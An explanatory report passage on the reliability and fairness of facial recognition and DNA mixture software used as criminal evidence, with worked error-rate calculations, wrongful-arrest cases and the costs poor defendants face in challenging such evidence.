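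Finally, the detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant. The judge must find probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe this person committed the crime, and usually knows only what the detective has written. Police got their warrant for Dillon after a McDonald's employee picked him from a line-up. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Dillon's behalf, says the application omitted the poor quality of the image and a search of licence plate readers that indicated his vehicles were not in the county. It says the application also omitted that an employee had called the suspect a "regular"; Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The prosecutor later dropped the charges.

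### A small error rate in a database of millions

Let *f* be the chance that the software gives two different people's photographs a score above the threshold. NIST models a search of *N* photographs as *N* separate comparisons. If the offender is not in the database, the chance that at least one innocent person appears on the list is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

and the average number of innocent people on it is *Nf*. The table assumes that *f* is one in 10 million.

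| Photographs in the database | Average number of wrong candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 12 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| 19 million | 1.9 | 85% |

An error rate that is negligible when searching a small town's records therefore produces a wrong candidate in most searches of a national database. To keep the chance of a wrong candidate at 1% with 12 million photographs, the error rate per comparison, *f*, would have to be about one in 1.2 billion. The model fits most algorithms but not all, and it treats the comparisons as independent.

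A detective with a candidate list needs to know how likely a person on it is to be the offender. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches of the 12-million database. The offender is in the database for 500 of these searches, and the software finds him in 450. The lists contain those 450 offenders and about 1,200 innocent people, so only 27% of the candidates are guilty. In about 350 searches, the offender is not in the database and the list contains only innocent people.

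### Accuracy by race, sex and age

Small differences between groups in *f*, the false match rate per comparison, can have large effects. In a search of a million photographs, raising *f* from one in 10 million to one in a million raises the chance of at least one wrong candidate from about 10% to 63%.

NIST studied such differences in 2019, and the group differences table in its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, still covers variation in error rates by age, sex and race. Most of the algorithms NIST has tested have shown bias, but the top-ranked ones show very low differences in the latest benchmarks, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. One vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), says NIST's latest results rank it first for searches of 12 million mugshots and in the top tier for fairness in false positives.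 This is a company's account of its own product, but it fits the general trend. Earlier findings of bias are therefore a poor guide to the best current software, though they may still apply to the software a particular police department uses.

British police were using software whose error rates varied much more between demographic groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this Cognitec software, which searches the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The table shows the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a candidate even though the person being searched for is not in the database. The figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

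| Person in the probe image | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches of each group, the software would return a wrong candidate for 4 white people and 990 Black women. The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, a difference hidden by the average for Black people.

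These rates apply to a low threshold, and a higher one would have reduced them. But Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied against a more accurate version of the system because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The forces had a real interest in keeping those leads, since a lost candidate may mean an unsolved crime. However, the extra leads came with many more wrong candidates, who were disproportionately women and people from ethnic minorities.

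The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought replacement facial recognition software with "no statistically significant bias" and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. That is encouraging, but a test with too few photographs can fail to find a significant difference even if the software is biased.

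NIST shows how an algorithm that applies the same threshold to everyone can still produce more false positives for one group while missing fewer of its true matches. Members of that group then face a higher risk of mistaken arrest, and offenders among them are easier to catch. Using separate thresholds for different groups raises the same difficulty as in risk scoring, because the software would first have to classify each face by race or sex.

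### Who is in the database

Even if facial recognition software were equally accurate for every race, Black residents would face a higher risk of false matches where a larger share of them are in the photo database. Suppose a city has 20,000 Black residents and 80,000 white residents, and its arrest-photo database contains 5,000 people of each race. A quarter of Black residents can then be falsely matched, compared with a sixteenth of white residents. If false matches are spread evenly over the photographs, an innocent Black resident is four times as likely as an innocent white resident to be falsely matched. Many people in the database may have been arrested because of where police patrolled, and some were never convicted.

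A wrong candidate tends to look like the person in the probe image, so if most of a department's searches are for Black suspects, most of its wrong candidates will probably be Black. A department could therefore use software with no measurable racial bias and still wrongly arrest Black people more often than other people.

Searching driving licence or social media photographs puts more people at risk of wrongful arrest. A search can lead police to someone they have never arrested, who lives in another state and has never left it.

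### Algorithm tests and police searches

A good result in a NIST test shows that an algorithm compares faces well, but not how often a police search leads to the right person. Mugshots are usually posed and well lit, while a detective may have only a grainy video frame of someone looking down. According to NIST's demographics page, the rate of missed matches depends strongly on image quality.

James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, estimated that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier case. That was a rough guess about older software, but an error rate that high is possible even with an algorithm that does well in tests, because his estimate covered the whole search, including bad images and offenders who were not in the database.

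Tests of the software also don't measure what officers do with the list of candidates it returns. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe officers who overlooked obvious differences between the candidate and the suspect. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Better software would help with some of these errors, but it may also find closer look-alikes, who would be harder for officers and witnesses to rule out.

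### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a facial recognition search, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother living in Tennessee. Lipps is now suing the city of Fargo and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. Most of what follows comes from her complaint, which no court has yet tested.

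The probe image was the photograph on the fake card, not a frame from the banks' cameras, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A thief can put anyone's picture on a fake card, so if this one did not show the thief, even perfect software would have led police to the wrong woman.

According to the complaint, Lipps differed from the woman on the surveillance footage in build, facial features and tattoos. Heck allegedly requested a warrant anyway. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) also reports allegations that Heck did not disclose where the probe image came from, and that West Fargo police thought the search result too weak to support charges on its own. Clearview AI, whose software the investigators used, tells police to treat its results only as leads.

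US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's four children. A Tennessee jail held her for 108 days. In a fundraising appeal quoted in Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026), she said that she had no bail and that nobody interviewed her. The false match may not explain all 108 days, because ABC News reports that the authorities were also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

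After her transfer to North Dakota, a court set a $100,000 bond, which she could not pay. She went free on Christmas Eve, when her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her bank would have had those records before the detective applied for the warrant, so an alibi check could have spared her about six months in jail.

Fargo declined to comment on the suit. Its police chief at the time had admitted in March 2026 that the investigation contained errors, and he apologised to the community but not to Lipps, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026).

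### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a screenshot from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. The search returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile (Uniting Now, 2026, *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*).

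Kilmer chose Osorio, for reasons the lawsuit does not explain. The lawsuit alleges that Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer made no further checks. The software had offered two different people as candidates, which was a reason for doubt. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

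Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that he had not violated any clearly established law. That is the usual test for qualified immunity, which protects US officials from many claims for damages. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

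The ruling means that an officer who relies on a match alone may have to pay damages. But it is an early decision by one trial court, which other courts need not follow, and nobody has yet proved the facts. It also does not settle how much corroboration is enough. A detective could point to a line-up, as police did in Dillon's case, or to his own view that two photographs look alike. Neither adds much if the software has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as fingerprints, phone location data or the stolen money, would better justify an arrest.

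Some places have adopted a stricter rule. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man its officers wrongly arrested, Detroit's police department no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Yu and Wessler write that Indiana has enacted a similar protection. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

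### The known cases and the missing ones

In 2024, Wessler knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect facial recognition results, and nearly all those arrested were Black. Yu and Wessler later listed 14 from 2019 to 2025, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June 2026. The list of 14 does not include Osorio or a North Carolina man whose arrest by the Jacksonville sheriff's office became public that June, so the total is at least 16.

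Most of the 14 people arrested are Black, but Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police wrongly accused of bank fraud, are white. At least seven of the arrests involved a line-up built around the software's candidate.

These cases are strong evidence that the harm occurs and that Black people have suffered a disproportionate share of it. They cannot show how much of the disparity comes from the algorithms and how much from arrest-photo databases, the choice of suspects or careless police work. Working that out would require data on the number of searches by race and what happened after each one.

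The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher. Police often do not tell defendants that they used facial recognition, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, and defendants who do not know about a facial recognition search cannot attribute a wrongful arrest to it. Judges may not know either. In a Cleveland murder case, police hid their use of the technology when they applied for a warrant to search a man's home, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge threw out the evidence found in the home, and prosecutors appealed.

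Most known wrongful arrests came to light because someone proved an alibi and prosecutors dropped the charges. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would probably not be counted.

### What an arrest costs someone without money

Dillon spent one night in jail, but he had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to post bond. Lipps could not post hers. When she left jail in Fargo, she had four cents and no winter coat, and the temperature was near 10°F (−12°C). She had lost her home, her car and her dog because she had been unable to pay her bills.

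Kimberlee Williams also spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in Maryland, and lost her job. When prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in mid-December without a phone or money, halfway across the country from her home. The North Carolina man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, another account of a mistaken Jacksonville arrest, Payne (2026) reports that the father lost $45,000 as well as his freedom.

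Money also affects how quickly someone can correct the mistake. A defendant at home can search old messages, ask an employer for timesheets and find people who saw him that day, but a defendant in jail depends on a lawyer to do it. Bank records cleared Lipps, but a person who lives on cash and has no regular job may have no such records to show that he was a thousand miles away.

Accusations from another state make this worse. Lipps and Williams each spent weeks or months in a local jail before officers took them to the state where the crime occurred and where the evidence and detectives were.

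### The case for police use

A camera image may be the only lead police have in a robbery or fraud, and a facial recognition search can suggest a name within minutes. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says in a model policy that the technology helps investigations and increases public safety, but does not by itself establish probable cause. Sarah Jones, the British policing minister, called it the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching, according to the AI Incident Database. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* reports that London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 in the year to March 2024.

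The 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States are a minimum, even if they seem few compared with the number of searches. The number of searches also does not show how many found the right person. Victims of crime, who are often poor themselves, also lose when police cannot identify an offender. A police force could resolve much of the disagreement by recording, for each search, whether later evidence confirmed or excluded the candidate.

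Police agencies also blame wrongful arrests on officers who break the rules. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the Florida system that police used to identify Dillon, told ABC News that its results "are never 'matches'" and that an officer must establish probable cause independently. This explanation fits the arrests of Lipps and Osorio, since a call to an employer or a bank might have cleared either of them. It is less convincing as a defence of the safeguards, because Osorio was jailed even though Florence already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

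Yu and Wessler argue for stronger limits and note that more than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition. A ban would prevent these errors, but police would also lose the correct leads. Detroit's rule lets police use the leads but requires other evidence before an arrest. It would have barred the Dillon warrant, which relied on a search result and a line-up, but it would not prevent an officer from hiding the search from the judge.

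## DNA mixture software and genetic diversity

DNA from the stolen car's steering wheel could support or undermine the facial recognition match, because it does not depend on what the driver looked like. But the swab contains cells from several people, so the laboratory uses software to estimate how strongly the mixture implicates the man accused of the theft. The estimate depends partly on how common his DNA variants are in a reference population. Using figures from the wrong population can overstate the evidence against him, and coincidental matches are more common in groups whose members' DNA varies less.

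### From a swab to a list of alleles

A forensic laboratory usually examines 20 or more places on the genome, each called a locus, where a short piece of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each version is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each locus. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine displays the alleles as peaks on a chart.

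One person's blood produces at most two alleles per locus, and different laboratories reliably get the same profile from a good sample. Mixtures of DNA from more than one person are harder to interpret. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), compares a mixture to several fingerprints left on top of one another. Two people can leave up to four alleles at a locus, and the chart does not show which alleles came from the same person. If the two share alleles, it may be unclear how many people contributed.

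Laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells, which has extended DNA testing from murders and sexual assaults to burglaries and car thefts. In such small samples, some alleles fail to appear (drop-out), and copying errors create false peaks that look like a minor contributor's alleles. Older manual methods assumed that every allele was visible. Probabilistic genotyping software instead assigns a weight to each of many possible combinations of contributors' alleles. Semi-continuous programs use only which alleles are present, while continuous ones also use the heights of the peaks. According to *When algorithms testify*, the two most widely used programs are STRmix and TrueAllele, both continuous. An analyst still makes important choices, such as how many contributors to assume.

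### The likelihood ratio at one locus

The software reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence *E* is under two hypotheses:

LR = Pr(*E* | the suspect contributed) / Pr(*E* | an unknown person contributed instead)

Suppose the swab has DNA from two people and shows alleles a, b, c and d at one locus. The car's owner has a and b, and the accused man has c and d. If he was the other contributor, those four alleles are exactly what the laboratory should see, so the top of the fraction is 1. If a stranger was, the stranger must also have c and d. Let *p* and *q* be the frequencies of c and d in the population. The stranger could have inherited c from the mother and d from the father or the reverse, so the probability is 2*pq*, and

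LR = 1/(2*pq*)

| Frequency of c and of d | Share of people with c and d | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 2% | 50 |
| 0.3 each | 18% | 5.6 |

If the true frequency of both alleles at a locus is 0.3 but the software uses 0.1, it overstates the evidence ninefold. Laboratories multiply the results from different loci because people inherit the loci independently, so the errors multiply too. Ninefold errors at three loci would overstate the evidence by a factor of 729. In practice, errors partly cancel, because a population in which some alleles are more common must have others that are rarer. *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* (Jobling, 2022) gives an example with three real loci, in which the same profile is about five times as common in a white American database as in an African American one.

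A likelihood ratio of 50 means that the evidence is 50 times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if a stranger did. Taking it to mean that the suspect is 50 times more likely to be the thief than not is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The ratio also does not show how the DNA got there, and he may have been a passenger in the car a week earlier.

### Reference populations and a New York case

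American laboratories generally take allele frequencies from samples of broad groups, such as African Americans, white Americans, Hispanics and Asians. In the 1990s, the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that these categories probably hid communities whose members mostly marry one another and whose allele frequencies differ from the average. The US National Research Council responded in 1996 by recommending a correction, θ, that treats people in the same community as slightly related. It proposed 0.01 for general use and 0.03 for some small, isolated populations. With the correction, the chance that a stranger shares the suspect's alleles c and d becomes

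2[θ + (1 − θ)*p*][θ + (1 − θ)*q*] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

When both frequencies are 0.1, the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 43 with θ at 0.01, and to 34 with θ at 0.03. Jobling says 0.01 is at least ten times the value researchers have measured in US populations, so it should favour defendants in most cases. But a correction of that size is too small to undo the ninefold error in the example.

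Butler and colleagues reproduce a calculation that shows how much such assumptions matter. The evidence is the same two-locus mixture throughout.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The victim is a known contributor | 4,143 |
| Both contributors are unrelated, no θ correction | 2,895 |
| The same, with θ at 0.01 | 1,144 |
| The alternative contributor is the suspect's brother | 8 |

Butler and colleagues therefore conclude that no sample has a single, true likelihood ratio. The low figure for a brother matters if police suspect one member of a family but have not tested the others.

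The choice of population became an issue in the case of Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic Jewish man in Brooklyn. The Forward's *Hasidic Man Convicted of Beating Black Student Gets Verdict Tossed* reports that prosecutors accused five Orthodox men of taking part in a 2013 attack that blinded Taj Patterson. Herskovic was the only one convicted at trial and was sentenced to four years. The Forensic Statistical Tool, a computer program, had calculated a likelihood ratio of 133, meaning that the DNA evidence was 133 times more likely if the mixture came from Herskovic and Patterson than if it came from Patterson and a stranger.

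An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2018. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the court criticised the analysis for using a "Caucasian" population without considering the genetic history of Hasidic Jews, and called 133 a relatively insubstantial number. On the official US scale, anything from 100 to 10,000 counts as "moderate support". But if 100 men, including Herskovic, had been equally likely sources of the DNA before the test, a ratio of 133 would raise the probability that it was his from 1% to only about 57%. The court itself described the result as making it 133 times more likely that the DNA came from him, which is the prosecutor's fallacy.

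The ruling does not show how much using the wrong population changed the figure, because nobody reported a calculation with Hasidic frequencies. The court also relied on conflicting accounts of the attack and on Patterson's inability to identify anyone. According to Hughes Hubbard's *New York Court of Appeals Finds Abuse of Discretion in DNA Evidence*, New York's highest court later held in two other cases that judges should not have admitted the program's results without a hearing on its reliability.

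### Why low diversity produces coincidental matches

Even when the software uses the right allele frequencies, chance matches are more common in groups with less genetic diversity. Geneticists measure a group's diversity at a locus as the chance that two alleles drawn at random differ. This equals 1 − Σ*pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the frequency of each allele. Five equally common alleles give a diversity of 0.80, and three give 0.67.

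For a clean sample from one person, the difference in genetic diversity hardly matters. If 13 loci each had five equally common alleles, the chance that two unrelated people had the same profile would be about one in 700 trillion. With three alleles per locus, the chance would be about one in 3 billion.

DNA mixtures leave much less room for error than samples from one person. Roughly, an innocent person fits a mixture at a locus if both of his alleles are among those on the chart. If the visible alleles make up 40% of all the alleles in his population, 16% of people fit at that locus, and only about one in 22 billion fits at all 13 loci. If they make up 80%, 64% of people fit at each locus and about one in 330 fits at all 13. The visible alleles' share rises with extra contributors, who add alleles to the chart, and with low genetic diversity, which makes each allele more common in the group.

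### Simulated mixtures from 83 groups

Flores, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, measured this effect with simulated people. They took allele frequencies from published studies and FBI data, and kept only the 83 groups for which the original researchers had reported informed consent. The groups' average genetic diversity across 13 loci ranged from 0.67 to 0.80.

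For each group, they simulated 100,000 mixtures for every number of contributors from two to six. They then used Forensim, a free semi-continuous program, to compare each mixture with a suspect who had not contributed. They gave the program the DNA profiles of all the other contributors and the correct group's frequencies. A likelihood ratio above 1 counted as a false positive.

False positives were more common in mixtures with more contributors and in groups with lower genetic diversity. With two contributors, 82 of the 83 groups had no false positives. With three, the highest rate was 15 in 100,000. With six, it was 930 in 100,000, in a group with a diversity of 0.68. For mixtures of three or more people, the correlation between a group's diversity and its false positive rate was very strong, between −0.82 and −0.91. The program almost never missed a suspect who had contributed.

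For three-person mixtures, the paper's abstract reports 36 groups with a rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher, while its results section reports 17 groups above that rate. Both counts can be right, because each group had 100,000 mixtures and a single false positive gives a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. Probably 19 groups had one false positive and 17 had more. The discussion section reports that 43% of groups reached this rate with two contributors, but 43% is 36 of 83, so the figure is probably for three. One false positive is too few to establish a group's rate, and the overall trend is much better evidence than either count.

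The researchers also tested 26 of the groups using one another's allele frequencies. In six-person mixtures, false positives tended to be more common when the reference group was genetically more distant from the contributors, and when it was more diverse than they were. With two low-diversity reference groups, the program missed up to 15% of the true contributors to these mixtures.

Flores and colleagues expect accuracy to be lower in real cases, where profiles often have missing alleles (drop-out) and the other contributors are often unknown. But two of their choices make false positives look more common than they would be in court. They counted any ratio above 1, although a ratio below 100 is "limited support" at best on the US scale, and they used 13 loci when many laboratories now test 20 or more. The link with diversity persisted when they required a higher ratio, but weakened when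 they raised the program's assumed drop-out rate.

It is also unclear which groups bear this risk. The original studies defined their groups by nationality, religion, language, tribe, caste and other labels, so Flores and colleagues identified the groups only by their diversity and declined to draw conclusions about named groups. The study therefore provides no evidence that Black defendants in general face more false positives than white defendants, and it did not cover income. Rori Rohlfs, who led the work, suggested that certain Indigenous, Latino or Pacific Islander groups might have lower diversity, according to Forensic Magazine's *Paper Claims DNA Analysis is Less Accurate*.

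### Commercial software and mixed populations

Nobody appears to have published a formal reply to the study or repeated it with STRmix or TrueAllele. Continuous programs use more of the information on the chart, so their false positive rates may well be lower. Flores and colleagues expect a similar trend with diversity but did not test this.

The available tests of commercial software are narrower. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* compared real mixtures with 10,000 random profiles from each of three ethnic populations. Comparisons with three broad populations cannot reveal a problem confined to a small group with low genetic diversity. A later study, *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems*, ran STRmix and two other programs on 152 pairs of samples from Portuguese police cases, but used only allele frequencies from white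 Americans.

*Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping* (Kruijver and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of STRmix. Some of the researchers work at the New Zealand institute that developed the program. They simulated 250 two-person mixtures, each with one African American and one white contributor, one of whom had left very little DNA. Without the θ correction, the likelihood ratio was up to a million times too high for some white contributors when only African American allele frequencies were used, and up to a billion times too high for some African American contributors when only white frequencies were used. All of these people had contributed DNA, so the errors overstated evidence against the right people. The study does not show how often the program would implicate someone innocent.

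Laboratories have two main ways to avoid choosing a single population. One is to calculate the ratio for each population and report the lowest. In the example with alleles c and d, that would be 5.6. The other is to combine the populations, weighting each by its share of possible contributors. For a simple case like the example, the formula is

1/LR = Σ *wₑ*/LR*ₑ*

where *wₑ* is the weight of population *e* and LR*ₑ* its likelihood ratio. With equal weights, 1/LR is the average of 1/50 and 1/5.6, or 0.10, so the combined ratio is 10.

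Reporting the lowest ratio assumes that all contributors come from the same population. Without θ, even this seemingly cautious method overstated the evidence for 13% of the simulated contributors. The table shows how three ways of combining populations performed with θ at 0.01.

| Method | Evidence overstated | Overstated more than tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone comes from the same population | 12.4% | 0.6% |
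| Each person may come from either population | 15.4% | 0% |
| STRmix's weighted average | 46.6% | 6.6% |

Most of the overstatements were small. Allowing each person to come from either population was the most accurate method for these mixtures. When both contributors came from the same population, however, it usually doubled the ratio, while STRmix's average was nearly always close to the correct figure. Kruijver and colleagues therefore found no method that was best for every mixture. None of these methods would solve the problem in Herskovic's case, because a laboratory cannot combine frequencies that nobody has collected.

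### Rare errors over many comparisons

A laboratory that makes enough comparisons should expect some false positives, as with facial recognition searches of a large database. The table shows how many to expect in 10,000 comparisons with people whose DNA is not in the mixture, using three false positive rates from Flores and colleagues' simulations.

| False positive rate | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
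|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 15 in 100,000 (highest, three contributors) | 1.5 | 78% |
| 930 in 100,000 (highest, six contributors) | 93 | Nearly 100% |

Requiring a high likelihood ratio reduces these errors. If the software's model and frequencies are right, the ratio averages no more than 1 among people who did not contribute to the sample. At most one in 50 of them can therefore have a ratio of 50 or more, and at most one in a million can have a ratio of a million or more. In the example, the software's frequencies imply that 2% of people have alleles c and d, which gives a ratio of 50. If the true frequencies are 0.3, 18% of people have those alleles, and the software still gives each of them a ratio of 50. Using the wrong reference population can therefore make coincidental matches more common than these limits allow.

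The true error rate can be much lower than this limit. In a New Orleans murder retrial in 2025, TrueAllele linked a man to DNA on a steering wheel with a ratio of 123,000. Cybergenetics' *Louisiana v Kendall Harrison*, the software company's account of the case, puts the chance of a false match that strong at 1 in 1.59 million. Giving a jury both numbers is good practice if the error rate comes from people like the defendant.

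The UK's DNA database held 6.6 million profiles in 2020. If each profile had that chance of a false match, a search of the database would still produce about four. A "cold hit", where the search first brings a person to police attention, therefore needs more corroboration than a match with someone the police already suspected.

As with arrest photographs, the risk also depends on who is in the database. Familial searching looks for an unknown offender's relatives in a DNA database. *The Influence of Relatives on the Efficiency and Error Rate* found that its false positive rates differed between populations, then used those rates to estimate who would be falsely identified if the database had the same racial make-up as California's prisons.

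### Clearing innocent suspects

The same calculation can help a defendant. If the man accused of the car theft had alleles e and f, neither of which appeared on the chart, he could have contributed to the mixture only if both had dropped out. The likelihood ratio would be far below 1, which is evidence that the DNA was not his. An analyst working by hand might have called the same mixture inconclusive, and the defendant would then have had no DNA evidence to show a jury.

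In 2019, a court overturned two men's convictions for a 1985 murder after more than 30 years. Boise State biologist Greg Hampikian and Cybergenetics chief scientist Mark Perlin helped with the case, according to the university. Hampikian called probabilistic genotyping "the best thing to happen to forensic DNA in decades". Such reversals depend on old evidence surviving and on somebody paying for a new analysis.

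Programs can disagree about how strong the evidence is for or against a suspect having contributed to a DNA mixture. In one double murder, TrueAllele gave likelihood ratios of around one millionth and STRmix gave ratios near one tenth, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide*. Both results suggest that the suspect did not contribute, but TrueAllele's is very strong evidence and STRmix's is weak. Cybergenetics says that the laboratory's settings limited STRmix to 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used all the data. That may explain the gap, but the company makes TrueAllele and so has an interest in the answer, and a stronger result is not necessarily more accurate.

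Flores and colleagues suggest that laboratories could refuse the mixtures most prone to error, such as those with more than three contributors or very little DNA from some of them. They also suggest using a larger θ and telling courts the false positive rate. Refusing complex mixtures would prevent some false links, but it could also deny an innocent person a result that would clear him. Laboratories would do better to analyse such mixtures and treat an incriminating result as weak until they have tested the program on similar mixtures from the relevant population. A defendant might still need access to the program's source code and an expert to check the result.

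## The cost of challenging software evidence

A defendant needs money to have an expert check a DNA program. He also needs time, and waiting is much harder in jail than at home. The man accused of the car theft has both a facial recognition result and a DNA calculation against him. To expose a mistake in either, his lawyer must learn that police or the laboratory used software, obtain the records and either the code or a working copy of the program, hire an expert and win a hearing on reliability. If the judge admits the evidence anyway, the lawyer must persuade a jury that it is unreliable.

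Suppose these steps take the invented times below, and prosecutors offer a 180-day sentence for a guilty plea, with credit for days already served.

| Step | Days it takes | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that software was used | 30 | 30 |
| Obtain the records | 60 | 90 |
| Obtain the code or a working copy | 120 | 210 |
| Hire an expert and test the program | 90 | 300 |
| Hearing on reliability | 60 | 360 |
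| Trial | 60 | 420 |

A defendant who cannot pay bail will have spent longer in jail than the offered sentence by the time his lawyer gets a copy of the program. From day 180, if the offer still stands, he could go free at once by pleading guilty, but he would stay in jail if he maintained his innocence. Even if he were certain to win at the hearing, he would spend twice as many days in jail as he would by pleading guilty. A defendant with savings faces the same steps, but he can wait at home, keep his job and pay an expert from the first week. An error that the wealthier defendant would expose may therefore go unchallenged in the poorer defendant's case, because his plea ends the case before anyone has tested the software.

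### What public defenders told researchers

The most detailed account of these steps is Jin and Salehi's *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024). Between December 2022 and August 2023, they interviewed 13 public defenders and four technologists, scientists and legal specialists who work with them about software the government uses as evidence or to find suspects, mainly facial recognition and DNA programs.

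Interviews like these can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Jin and Salehi recruited interviewees through a professional mailing list and their own contacts, which probably favoured lawyers who had already fought over software. Only one of the 17 had worked on cases in the Midwest, and some could not describe particular cases because of confidentiality. Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors, judges, police, laboratories or software companies, who might explain the same events differently.

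The evidence on workload is firmer. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county-based public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer per year. A lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year and takes 150 felonies has about 13 hours for each. A challenge to a DNA program that took 80 hours would use the time meant for six clients. In New Orleans, some defenders had so many misdemeanour cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client.

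### Finding out about the software

A lawyer can spot software in a case file within minutes, but only if the file mentions it and the lawyer recognises the wording. Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees believed police deliberately hid facial recognition searches. The defence would receive a report of an eyewitness identification but nothing about how police had found the suspect.

Defense lawyers can miss the use of DNA software even when nobody hides it. A traditional report might give the chance that a random person has the defendant's profile as one in 5 billion. A report from DNA software might instead give a likelihood ratio, such as the evidence being 5 billion times more probable if the defendant contributed than if the defendant did not. The two are easy to confuse, and a lawyer who does not know the difference has no reason to ask about a program. Even Jin and Salehi's example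 of a likelihood ratio reverses the hypotheses, so as printed it would help to clear the defendant.

The man accused of the car theft has been in jail for 30 days, and the plea would add another 150. If his lawyer doesn't know about the facial recognition search, they will discuss the offer as though a witness had identified him without its help. Wooten (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* that New York state lawmakers were considering such rules in late November 2026, and that defence lawyers warned them about undisclosed use.

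### Getting the records

Requesting records takes a lawyer a few hours, but the wait for an answer can be long. Some of the people Jin and Salehi interviewed described clients who stayed in jail while the defence waited. One said prosecutors sometimes misread the request, and another said material sometimes arrived just before trial. When the answer comes late, the lawyer has to choose between going to trial unprepared and asking for a delay that keeps the client in jail.

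Some records were never created or kept. One defender described a facial recognition system that returned about 200 candidates, but officers had to save only a screenshot of the first eight. Someone else asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none.

Laboratories can also rerun a DNA program under different assumptions, such as that the suspect's brother was the contributor, which can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. The defence may have to ask the same laboratory that did the original test. One interviewee said that laboratories often told prosecutors about such requests and asked their permission first, which can reveal the defence's strategy. Several interviewees felt that laboratories sided with prosecutors, while others had no trouble consulting their local laboratory. Defendants who can pay for a private analysis do not have to risk revealing their strategy in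 this way.

### Trade secrets and the Loomis ruling

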